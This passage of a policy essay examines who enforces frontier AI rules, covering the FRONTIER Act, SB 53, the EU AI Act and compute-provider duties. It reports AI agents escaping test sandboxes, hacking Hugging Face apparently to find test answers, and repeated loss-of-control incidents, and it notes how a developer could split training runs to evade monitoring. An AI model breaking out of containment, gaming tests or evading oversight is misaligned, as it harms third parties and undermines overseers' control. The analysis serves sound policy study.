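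The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. Its new flight-control software could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

Years before the crashes, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. A House committee found in a 2020 report that Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew this but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 survey of such employees at Boeing, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

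The licensing requirement kept the 737 MAX out of service only until the FAA approved it, and after that somebody had to decide to stop it. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The FAA warned pilots but let the plane keep flying. It grounded the plane three days after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

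The FRONTIER Act avoids the most obvious conflict of interest in the Boeing case, because IVO staff would not work for the developer. But the imbalance in expertise could easily recur, since an Under Secretary with a small staff would depend on what the IVOs chose to explain, just as the FAA depended on Boeing's employees. And the Secretary of Commerce, like the FAA after the first crash, could act on a warning but would not be required to.

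The case does not show that delegation is always a mistake. American airlines had an excellent safety record for years while the FAA relied on delegation, and the FAA could hardly have hired enough engineers to do all the work itself. Congress kept the system after the crashes but tightened it in 2020, requiring the FAA to approve each employee who does the delegated work and forbidding managers to interfere with them.

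### The case for the bill and the objections

The sponsors argue in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) that the bill concentrates on the few companies that could cause a catastrophe and gives them one national standard. King adds that the bill leaves technical methods to the IVOs, so Congress would not have to rewrite the law whenever models changed. He expects competition to reward good IVOs, because no developer wants a slow or incompetent one, and expects the threat of revocation to deter biased work.

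OpenAI backs the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Many safety advocates do too. In *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". AVERI also praises the bill in the same document, but wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. This is a serious concern, because the bill's limits on state laws would take effect even if the Under Secretary had not yet licensed an IVO.

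The new office would be weak. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, who would have no fixed term and no protection from dismissal. Recent court rulings have made it hard for Congress to provide such protection. An Under Secretary who revoked a well-connected IVO's licence might therefore lose her job. The bill also appropriates no money. Developers' fees would cover the cost of registration, but not the much harder work of judging IVOs.

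The office would have no general power to demand documents or question witnesses either. This matters less for very large developers, because the Under Secretary can order new assessments and read the IVO's evidence. For other developers, she would depend mostly on what they and their auditors sent her, and on tips from the public. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that whistleblowers have no way to report violations. Any member of the public could confidentially report a safety incident, but the bill would not stop a developer from sacking an employee who did so. This is a serious omission, since the KPMG leak came to light because a partner spoke up.

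Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has promoted the IVO model, wants the government to be able to make companies fix known weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. Broadband Breakfast quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology making a similar point, that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Giving the Under Secretary power to order corrective action would address much of this criticism, because a poor assessment could then lead to a response short of an emergency ban.

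The direct cost to industry looks modest. Brundage and colleagues estimated that the most intensive audits might cost several million dollars a year, while a very large developer spends billions on AI. Delays and the risk of leaked secrets could cost more. At a December panel, Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, argued that lawmakers should first define what an audit measures and which standards apply (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). King considers the lack of fixed technical standards a strength. Both have a point. Fixed standards would soon become outdated, but without any it would be hard to prove that an IVO had done its job badly.

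### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act is not law. The House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said that a combined AI bill could be ready for a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By November the Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties (Crowell & Moring).

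The Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections, and Trahan began rewriting the bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that she may advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. It would also leave stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trahan published a summary on 19 November but had not released the full text by the end of the month.

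Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Keith reports that, of the three speakers at the December panel, a Utah legislator was not confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and a privacy advocate did not expect one.

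## Public authorities that may choose not to enforce

Until Congress passes something like the FRONTIER Act, the main binding rules on frontier AI in the United States are state laws. Each relies on an attorney general who may sue a developer but does not have to. This enforcement discretion is easy to confuse with two other reasons for not enforcing. *Incapacity* means that an authority wants to act but lacks the staff, evidence or legal power. *Capture* means that its officials put the companies' interests ahead of the public's, perhaps because they hope to work for those companies.

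Suppose the invented state changes its law so that the commissioner may fine developers but no longer has to. She knows that three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, broke the testing rule last year, and she fines none of them. Alder ran its test a day late and did no harm, so she spends her time on other things. She would fine Birch, but the proof is somewhere in two million pages of records and she has only two assistants. She doesn't fine Cedar because its chief executive has mentioned a job to her. A bigger budget would help with Birch, and a rule about later employment might help with Cedar. But outsiders can't tell the three cases apart, because she doesn't have to explain why she closed them.

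California has reason to worry about both incapacity and capture. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", so his office presumably thought it had too few. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California backs down on AI laws* (2025), technology companies spent millions on lobbying and threatened to relocate, and Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed a bill on children's use of chatbots.

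The state budget has also come to depend on AI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) cites a figure of $366 billion for this year's AI-related venture capital in California, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. It reports that the money helped turn a state deficit into a surplus. A governor who vetoes a bill to protect jobs isn't necessarily captured by the industry, since jobs are a legitimate public concern, but a state that depends so heavily on two companies has a motive to be lenient with them.

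### Why the law leaves officials a choice

A duty to punish every breach would often waste effort. If a developer published a change to its safety framework one day after the 30-day deadline, an attorney general with such a duty would have to sue over it and neglect something more serious. Officials also need room to judge whether their evidence would convince a court. And if they could never be lenient with a company that reported its own mistake, fewer companies would report their mistakes.

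American federal courts rarely review an agency's decision not to enforce a rule. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners sentenced to death asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections, which it had never approved, and the agency declined. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume that they can't review such refusals, though Congress can rebut the presumption by giving an agency guidelines to follow. The Court reasoned in part that an agency that does nothing generally doesn't coerce anyone. That is true, but inaction can still leave people at risk from a dangerous AI model.

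Authorities may still be able to choose not to enforce a law that says they "shall" act. A Colorado statute provided that police "shall arrest" anyone who violated a restraining order. Jessica Gonzales called the police repeatedly after her estranged husband took their three daughters in breach of such an order, and he killed the girls that night. In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled that she had no constitutional entitlement to police enforcement of the order, partly because American police have long exercised discretion under statutes that seem mandatory.

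Some countries require authorities to enforce the law, which narrows their discretion but doesn't remove it. German prosecutors must generally pursue a crime when they have enough evidence, and a victim can sometimes ask a court to order a prosecution. But German law lets authorities decide whether to impose administrative fines, the usual penalty for something like a missing safety report. Italy's constitution obliges prosecutors to prosecute, yet they have far more cases than they can handle and must choose which to take first. Even an official who must fine every breach can decide that no breach occurred.

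### What can limit the choice

A legislature can require officials to publish their reasons for closing a file. Under such a rule, the commissioner could easily defend her decision on Alder, but she would have to lie to defend her decision on Cedar. Courts can also intervene when an authority stops enforcing a law altogether. In 1968 the English Court of Appeal considered a secret instruction under which London's police had largely stopped enforcing the gaming laws in clubs. The police withdrew the policy during the case. The judges made clear that they could have intervened against a blanket refusal to enforce the law, although they would not tell the police how to handle individual cases.

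Private lawsuits go further, because they make enforcement depend less on the official's decision. Under the US Clean Water Act, a citizen harmed by pollution can give 60 days' notice and then sue the polluter, unless the government is already pursuing the case diligently. Companies dislike such rules because they invite weak lawsuits, which is a real risk when the standard is as vague as "follow your safety framework". Plaintiffs also struggle to show injury from a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

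Complaints and whistleblowers' reports inform an official of possible violations, so she can't claim ignorance, but they don't force her to act. A legislature can threaten to cut the budget of an office that doesn't enforce the rules, but carrying out the threat would leave the office able to do even less. Voters are the final check in theory, but they choose an attorney general on a whole record of crime, fraud and consumer cases, and AI may be a very small part of that record.

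### SB 53, link by link

California's SB 53 uses few of these limits. O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes the duties the law places on developers. A frontier developer with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, review it every year and follow it. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services its assessment of the risks from using its models internally. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new model and notify the Office of a "critical safety incident" within 15 days.

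The Office of Emergency Services collects these reports but cannot fine anyone. From January 2027, it must give the legislature and governor an anonymized yearly summary of incidents, so readers may not be able to tell which developer had a problem that the attorney general ignored.

The Act bars developers from punishing employees who assess or manage critical safety risks for disclosing a serious danger to public safety or a violation of the Act. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for disclosures. An employee who is fired for speaking up can sue over the dismissal, but not over the safety violation itself.

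SB 53 sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but if the attorney general does not seek them, no one else can. No auditor has to look for violations, so his office must find them in published documents or wait for an employee, a journalist or a watchdog to point them out.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a watchdog, made the first public accusation that a company had violated SB 53 about six weeks after the law took effect. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the group accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. The model was the first that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The framework called for measures against models that deceive their developers, sabotage safety research or hide their abilities,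 and the Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had applied them.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". It interpreted the framework as requiring the extra measures only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that this model lacked such autonomy. But OpenAI also described the framework's wording as ambiguous, while Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought it was unambiguous. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test for autonomy and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

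A court might have found this a hard case. Judges often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, which would hurt OpenAI, but they tend to read an ambiguous law that imposes penalties in the defendant's favour. Nobody has settled which approach should apply to a document that a company writes and a statute then makes binding. An attorney general might sensibly prefer a clearer breach for the first test of a new law, because losing would weaken the law. But if he never brings a case over a disputed clause, developers will learn that vague commitments are the safest to make.

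The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Ten months later, it has announced no outcome. It may have investigated and found no violation, may still be investigating, or may never have opened a case.

Another accusation came in September when, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, the Midas Project said that OpenAI had failed to publish the risk levels it had promised for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra in its newer Frontier Governance Framework. That framework, published in May, has four risk categories, including loss of control. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it considers the basis of its approach. The Midas Project objected that the older document has no separate assessment for loss of control. This complaint looks easier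 to check than the first, because a reader can see whether a document contains a risk level without measuring autonomy.

### The Hugging Face hack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Agents running on those models broke out of the supposedly isolated test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July. Its investigators thought the agents were looking for the test answers.

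Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena for information at the end of the month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) described a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI's models. He sued on 16 November, and his complaint alleges that OpenAI told his investigators of more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents during testing, although it had made only 27 public. If this is true, an inquiry can uncover a lot even if it never leads to a penalty.

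IBTimes UK also describes an alleged episode from 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, in which an agent got out of its test environment and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the training run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened.

OpenAI disputes the state's account. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated. Bonta's office complains that the company left questions unanswered, while OpenAI says it briefed the office several times (Myrow, *California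 sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026).

#### Why California used older laws

CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* lists two claims, public nuisance and violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Both are much older than SB 53, which does not clearly cover the hack. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. Most kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or harm on that scale. A model deceiving its developer to evade controls can also count as a reportable incident, but lawyers could dispute at length whether agents that cheat on a test have done that.

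The older law has smaller penalties but gives courts more flexibility in counting violations. California is seeking up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and it has named two OpenAI entities. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $400,000, compared with $80 million at SB 53's maximum. But courts can also count each misleading statement as a violation. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations.

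The attorney general, district attorneys and some city attorneys can all seek penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, so if one office does not act, another still could.

Money may matter less in this case than the other remedies. California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from the alleged misconduct. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could order better monitoring of AI agents, and that the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement could prevent both. No court had ruled on the allegations when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* appeared.

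#### Other authorities

Several other authorities had acted before California sued. In August, Iowa's attorney general led a coalition of 15 states that demanded information from OpenAI. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices nationally, is investigating the whole industry. Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI's frontier work unless outsiders oversee it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. None of these authorities appears to have penalised anyone for the hack by early December.

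Public Citizen and other non-profits also sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, a few days before California did, asking for a halt to further AI development, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*. The non-profits may struggle to show that they suffered a particular injury. Hugging Face did suffer one, but in September it agreed to a takeover by Nvidia, which sells chips to OpenAI and may not want to sue a good customer.

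The attorney general filed a lawsuit less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the hack, but the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex has led to no public action in ten months. The hack had an identifiable victim, a confession and worldwide publicity, while the complaint concerned a clause in a safety document and nobody could point to any harm. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but a busy elected official could be expected to act this way. Such behavior is a poor fit for SB 53, which is meant to get developers to manage risks before anyone is hurt.

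### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, closely resemble SB 53. In both states, the attorney general can seek the main penalties but does not have to. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that penalties in both states can reach $3 million for later violations, and that developers must report incidents within 72 hours.

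| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who seeks or imposes the main penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Compulsory yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 | No |

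New York also has a specialised office in its Department of Financial Services, which normally supervises banks and insurers. The office's staff will have less excuse for overlooking a frontier developer than an attorney general who handles legal business for the whole state. But if they find a serious breach, they will still need the attorney general to take it to court.

The Illinois audit makes it harder for the attorney general to claim ignorance, because the attorney general receives the auditor's report, which also appears on the developer's website. If the report records a serious departure from the developer's framework and no lawsuit follows, journalists and rival candidates can ask why. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could at least have said which reading of the framework OpenAI's staff had followed before the release.

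All three laws place few duties on anyone other than the developer. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have placed duties on compute providers and auditors.

### The European Commission

The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, is the only enforcer of the European Union's AI Act for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models, restrict or withdraw a model from the European market, and impose fines. Fines can reach 3% of yearly turnover, so a developer with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of €600 million. The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 would be negligible for a company of that size.

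A panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a *qualified alert* if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, but the alert doesn't oblige it to. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the panel met on 9 October to discuss agents that had escaped from their developers' control, and the AI Office followed its advice to ask Anthropic and OpenAI for information.

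#### Whether anyone can make the Commission act

A developer that the Commission fines can challenge the fine in the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. People who want the Commission to fine a developer have much weaker rights. Companies that build products on someone else's general-purpose model may lodge a complaint against the model's developer, but the Act gives ordinary citizens no similar right.

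The EU treaties allow a lawsuit against an institution that fails to act. The complainant must first call on the institution to act. If it has not stated its position within two months, the complainant has another two months to sue. In 2015 Sweden won such a case because the Commission had missed a legal deadline for setting criteria to identify chemicals that disrupt hormones. But the law in that case required the Commission to act, whereas the AI Act provides that it *may* fine a developer. A government that sued because the Commission had not fined a developer would probably lose, and a private citizen would have trouble even getting the case heard.

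EU competition law shows how the AI Act could be stricter without making fines compulsory. The Commission need not investigate every complaint about a cartel, but it must consider the facts carefully and give a formal complainant reasons for rejecting a complaint. The complainant can then challenge the rejection in court. A similar right under the AI Act would have let researchers or civil society groups challenge a decision like California's apparent inaction over GPT-5.3-Codex.

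Political control of the Commission is blunt, because the European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote but not a single commissioner. Few members would bring down the EU's executive for failing to examine an AI model.

#### The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude model broke into three organisations' systems during tests. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* attributes this to a testing partner's faulty set-up, which gave the model real internet access instead of a simulation. Officially, the Commission has only requested information and is assessing the replies it received from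 both companies on 24 November.

The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the escapes. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official told journalists that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model gets out and affects the EU market.

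Both positions are reasonable. The exemption protects laboratories from having to satisfy a regulator before every experiment, and it contains no exception for experiments that go wrong. It does exclude testing "in real world conditions", but the Act seems to mean planned trials, and the attack on Hugging Face was not planned. In support of the other position, the Act's duties for the most powerful models include managing risks that stem from their development. That duty would achieve little if everything before release were exempt.

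According to CBS News, only one of the two models that OpenAI first named was unreleased. This may help the Commission, because OpenAI would have to explain why the exemption still covered the other model. However, the timing may help OpenAI, because the hack happened in July, before the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August. The Commission might have to rely on failures that continued after that date, such as an uncorrected risk assessment.

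The Commission also has diplomatic reasons to hesitate. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects the cases to add to tensions. The Commission has discretion to weigh a trade dispute against the safety of AI tests, and it could drop the investigations without disclosing which consideration led to the decision.

### Who can dismiss the enforcer

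An official who can lose her job for bringing a case may decide not to bring it. Congress long tried to protect some federal enforcers by letting the president fire them only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court has removed most of that protection.

*Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010) concerned the board that inspects American audit firms. At the time, the SEC could dismiss the board's members only for serious misconduct, and the Supreme Court assumed that the president could dismiss the SEC's commissioners only for cause. A president who thought the board was doing a bad job therefore couldn't remove its members or force the SEC to. The Court held, by five votes to four, that combining the two protections was unconstitutional, and it struck down the one for board members.

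Further cases in 2020 and 2021 removed protection against dismissal from the heads of two other agencies, according to Ballotpedia. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities". The FTC's founding statute allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this restriction was unconstitutional, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026).

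Chief Justice John Roberts argued that such officials "exercise the president's power, not their own", and so must answer to him. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the ruling turned the president's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed into "a license to act in defiance of those very laws". Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026) quotes both.

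Roberts's argument is a serious answer to the regress of enforcement. If an independent agency does nothing, voters have nobody to blame, because they never chose its members and the president can say he has no control over it. If the president does control the agency, voters can hold him or his party responsible at an election.

But the old statute already let a president dismiss a commissioner for neglect of duty. The ruling therefore mainly affects commissioners who do things the president dislikes, including enforcing a law too vigorously. It also makes inaction somewhat easier to punish, since neglect is difficult to prove and a commissioner who thinks AI cases are a low priority isn't clearly neglecting anything. Whether presidential control strengthens or weakens enforcement depends on what the president wants. Trump opposes a slowdown in AI development, and the FTC commissioners who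 oversee the investigation of AI laboratories now know that he can dismiss them over it. There is no evidence that he has threatened to.

The ruling also limits the design of any federal "auditor of auditors". Roberts left open the possibility of protecting an agency that uses no executive power. A body that only inspected auditors and published its findings might qualify, but one that could fine them or revoke their licences probably would not. The Court treats the Federal Reserve separately, but Congress is unlikely to persuade the justices that an AI regulator resembles a central bank. The National Constitution Center reports that, in another ruling the same day, the Court found that the administration had failed to let a Federal Reserve governor argue her case before dismissing her.

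State attorneys general are in a stronger position because those of California, New York and Illinois are elected, so neither the president nor their own governor can dismiss them. Voters can hold them accountable, but only every four years. If a federal agency and a state attorney general decide independently whether to enforce, they are less likely to both leave the same breach unpunished. This is a good argument for keeping state enforcers, and it counts against the FRONTIER Act's limits on state AI laws. But the states may all fail to enforce if they fear losing the same companies.

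A state could preserve an attorney general's discretion and still require a short public statement, within perhaps six months of a substantial complaint, of whether the office has closed the case and why, with an exception for open investigations. An attorney general might ignore that duty too, but the Midas Project would at least know that he had ignored it.

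## Cloud and chip companies as regulated parties and as enforcers

An attorney general who suspects that a developer has broken its safety framework must rely mostly on the developer's own documents. The company that rents chips to the developer keeps separate records of how many chips the developer used and for how long, and it can switch them off. A law can give this compute provider duties of its own, such as protecting its customers' models from theft. The law can also require the provider to check its customers, which makes a private company one of the enforcers.

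*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) made an early and detailed case for treating compute providers as both regulated parties and enforcers. It compared them to banks, which must identify their customers, keep records and act to stop illegal payments.

### Why chips are easier to watch than models

A trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy, but a chip is only in one place at a time. Few companies can make the best chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them. Frontier training also needs many chips at once. Heim and colleagues estimated that reaching 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then among the best available, for 90 days. A cloud provider can hardly overlook a customer of that size, and it can calculate from the bill alone the largest training run the customer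 could have done.

Providers know much more about the size of a job than about its content. They often already monitor how much power a cluster draws and how hard its chips are working. Providers can probably use these readings to tell training from running a finished model for users, because training keeps thousands of chips steadily busy exchanging data with one another, with little traffic to the internet. But providers don't normally look at a customer's code or data, so a provider could notice that a developer had trained a huge model, but not that the developer had skipped the safety tests in its framework.

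Automatic detection also makes mistakes. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, software that sorted AI jobs by type was right 95% of the time. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs a month, ten of them frontier training runs, and its software misclassifies 5% of each kind. The software would catch nine or ten of the training runs and wrongly flag about 500 other jobs. The provider would do better to start with the few customers that rent tens of thousands of chips and ask them what they are doing.

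A developer could try to avoid notice by splitting a training run of 10^26 operations equally among five providers. Each provider would record 2 × 10^25 operations, well below a 10^26 threshold. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest measuring the rate of computing as well as the total, since a customer using 60,000 chips stands out even if it leaves after eighteen days.

### Four duties for a provider

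| Duty | What the provider does | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Know the customer | Finds out who is renting the chips and who owns that company | Customers can hide behind shell companies |
| Keep records | Stores who used how many chips, and when | Not much, since it needs most of this for billing |
| Report large training runs | Tells the government when a run passes a set size | Customers can split or disguise a run |
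| Refuse service | Turns a customer away or cuts it off | The provider loses the income |

A cloud provider could identify every customer and keep perfect records without affecting anyone's conduct, because records matter only if an official asks for them. Reporting a training run gives officials a reason to act, but the run continues unless they do so or the provider stops it directly by refusing service.

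A duty to refuse service also needs a clear rule about when to refuse. Cloud companies have no special ability to judge whether a model is safe. But Heim and colleagues point out that a law could forbid them to rent out chips for a training run above a compute threshold until the developer proves that it has notified the government or obtained any approval it needs. The provider would then check a document, much as an airline checks passports.

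### Two American attempts to regulate cloud companies

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required the owners of very large computing clusters to tell the government where the clusters were and how powerful they were. It also led the Commerce Department to propose a rule on cloud companies in January 2024. According to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024), the rule would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify foreign customers' identities and report large AI training runs. The Secretary of Commerce could have banned or restricted customers from particular foreign jurisdictions. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* notes that violations would have carried civil and criminal penalties.

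President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and Commerce does not seem to have finalised the rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. The rule would have covered only foreign customers. American developers were supposed to report their own large runs, and Heim and colleagues wanted cloud companies to keep records on them too, so that the government could compare the two.

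California's SB 1047 would have covered American customers. Whenever a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the provider would have had to identify the customer, its method of payment and its purpose, and assess whether it intended to train such a model. The provider would also have had to keep records for seven years, give them to the attorney general on request, and be able to shut down the customer's training or models promptly. The bill did not specify when the provider should shut them down.

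The attorney general could have sought up to $50,000 from a provider for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, capped at $10 million for related violations. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. SB 53, which he signed a year later, left out the duties on providers. No American law in force in December 2026 appears to require a cloud company to tell anyone that an American developer has started a large training run.

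### Export controls reach rented chips

The American rules on computing power now in force aim to keep it from rivals, above all China. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues export licences and investigates violations. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, and the civil fine on a large deal can be twice the deal's value. BIS can also ban a company from exporting.

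For years, a Chinese company that these controls prevented from buying a chip could rent the same chip in a Malaysian data centre. This was possible because BIS had advised in January 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was outside its export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

A new BIS rule, in force since 19 November 2026, narrows the gap. Exporters of advanced chips need a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the agency's measure of chip power, which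 is roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 units each. A cluster of that size would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, so the rule applies far below the scale of frontier training.

The rule makes each company in the supply chain responsible for questioning the next. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers must ask whether a data centre's customers are Chinese or from another restricted country. The data centre is expected to have checked who owns its customers. If it can't or won't answer, the supplier must resolve the doubt before shipping, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This gives data centres a reason to answer, because one that refuses risks losing its supply of chips.

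But the agency's legal power to do all this is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026), the House passed that bill, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but it has not become law. A cloud company that BIS fines for renting out chips could argue that Congress never gave the agency this power.

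BIS may also enforce the rule half-heartedly because it didn't write it. The agency announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

Some export rules rely on a Chinese company to check who uses the chips. In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences for some chip sales to China case by case. One condition in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) is that the buyer must screen its own customers to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. American officials would have great difficulty checking whether the buyer had done this.

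| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identification for cloud companies | Proposed in 2024, not finalised | Civil and criminal penalties |
| SB 1047's duties on providers | Vetoed in 2024 | Fines of up to $10 million in total |
| AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips | Dropped in May 2025, formally rescinded in November 2026 | Export penalties |
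| Export licences for chips | In force | Prison, fines, loss of export rights |
| BIS rule on remote access | In force since 19 November | Export penalties, if the courts uphold the rule |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House | Export penalties |
| AI Overwatch Act and Chip Security Act | Likely to be part of the annual defence bill, not yet law | Presumably export penalties |

The AI Overwatch Act would restrict both sales of newer chips to China and Chinese companies' remote access to chips elsewhere. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December to put it in the defence bill, along with the Chip Security Act. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for decades, so both have a good chance of becoming law.

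### How many people enforce the chip rules

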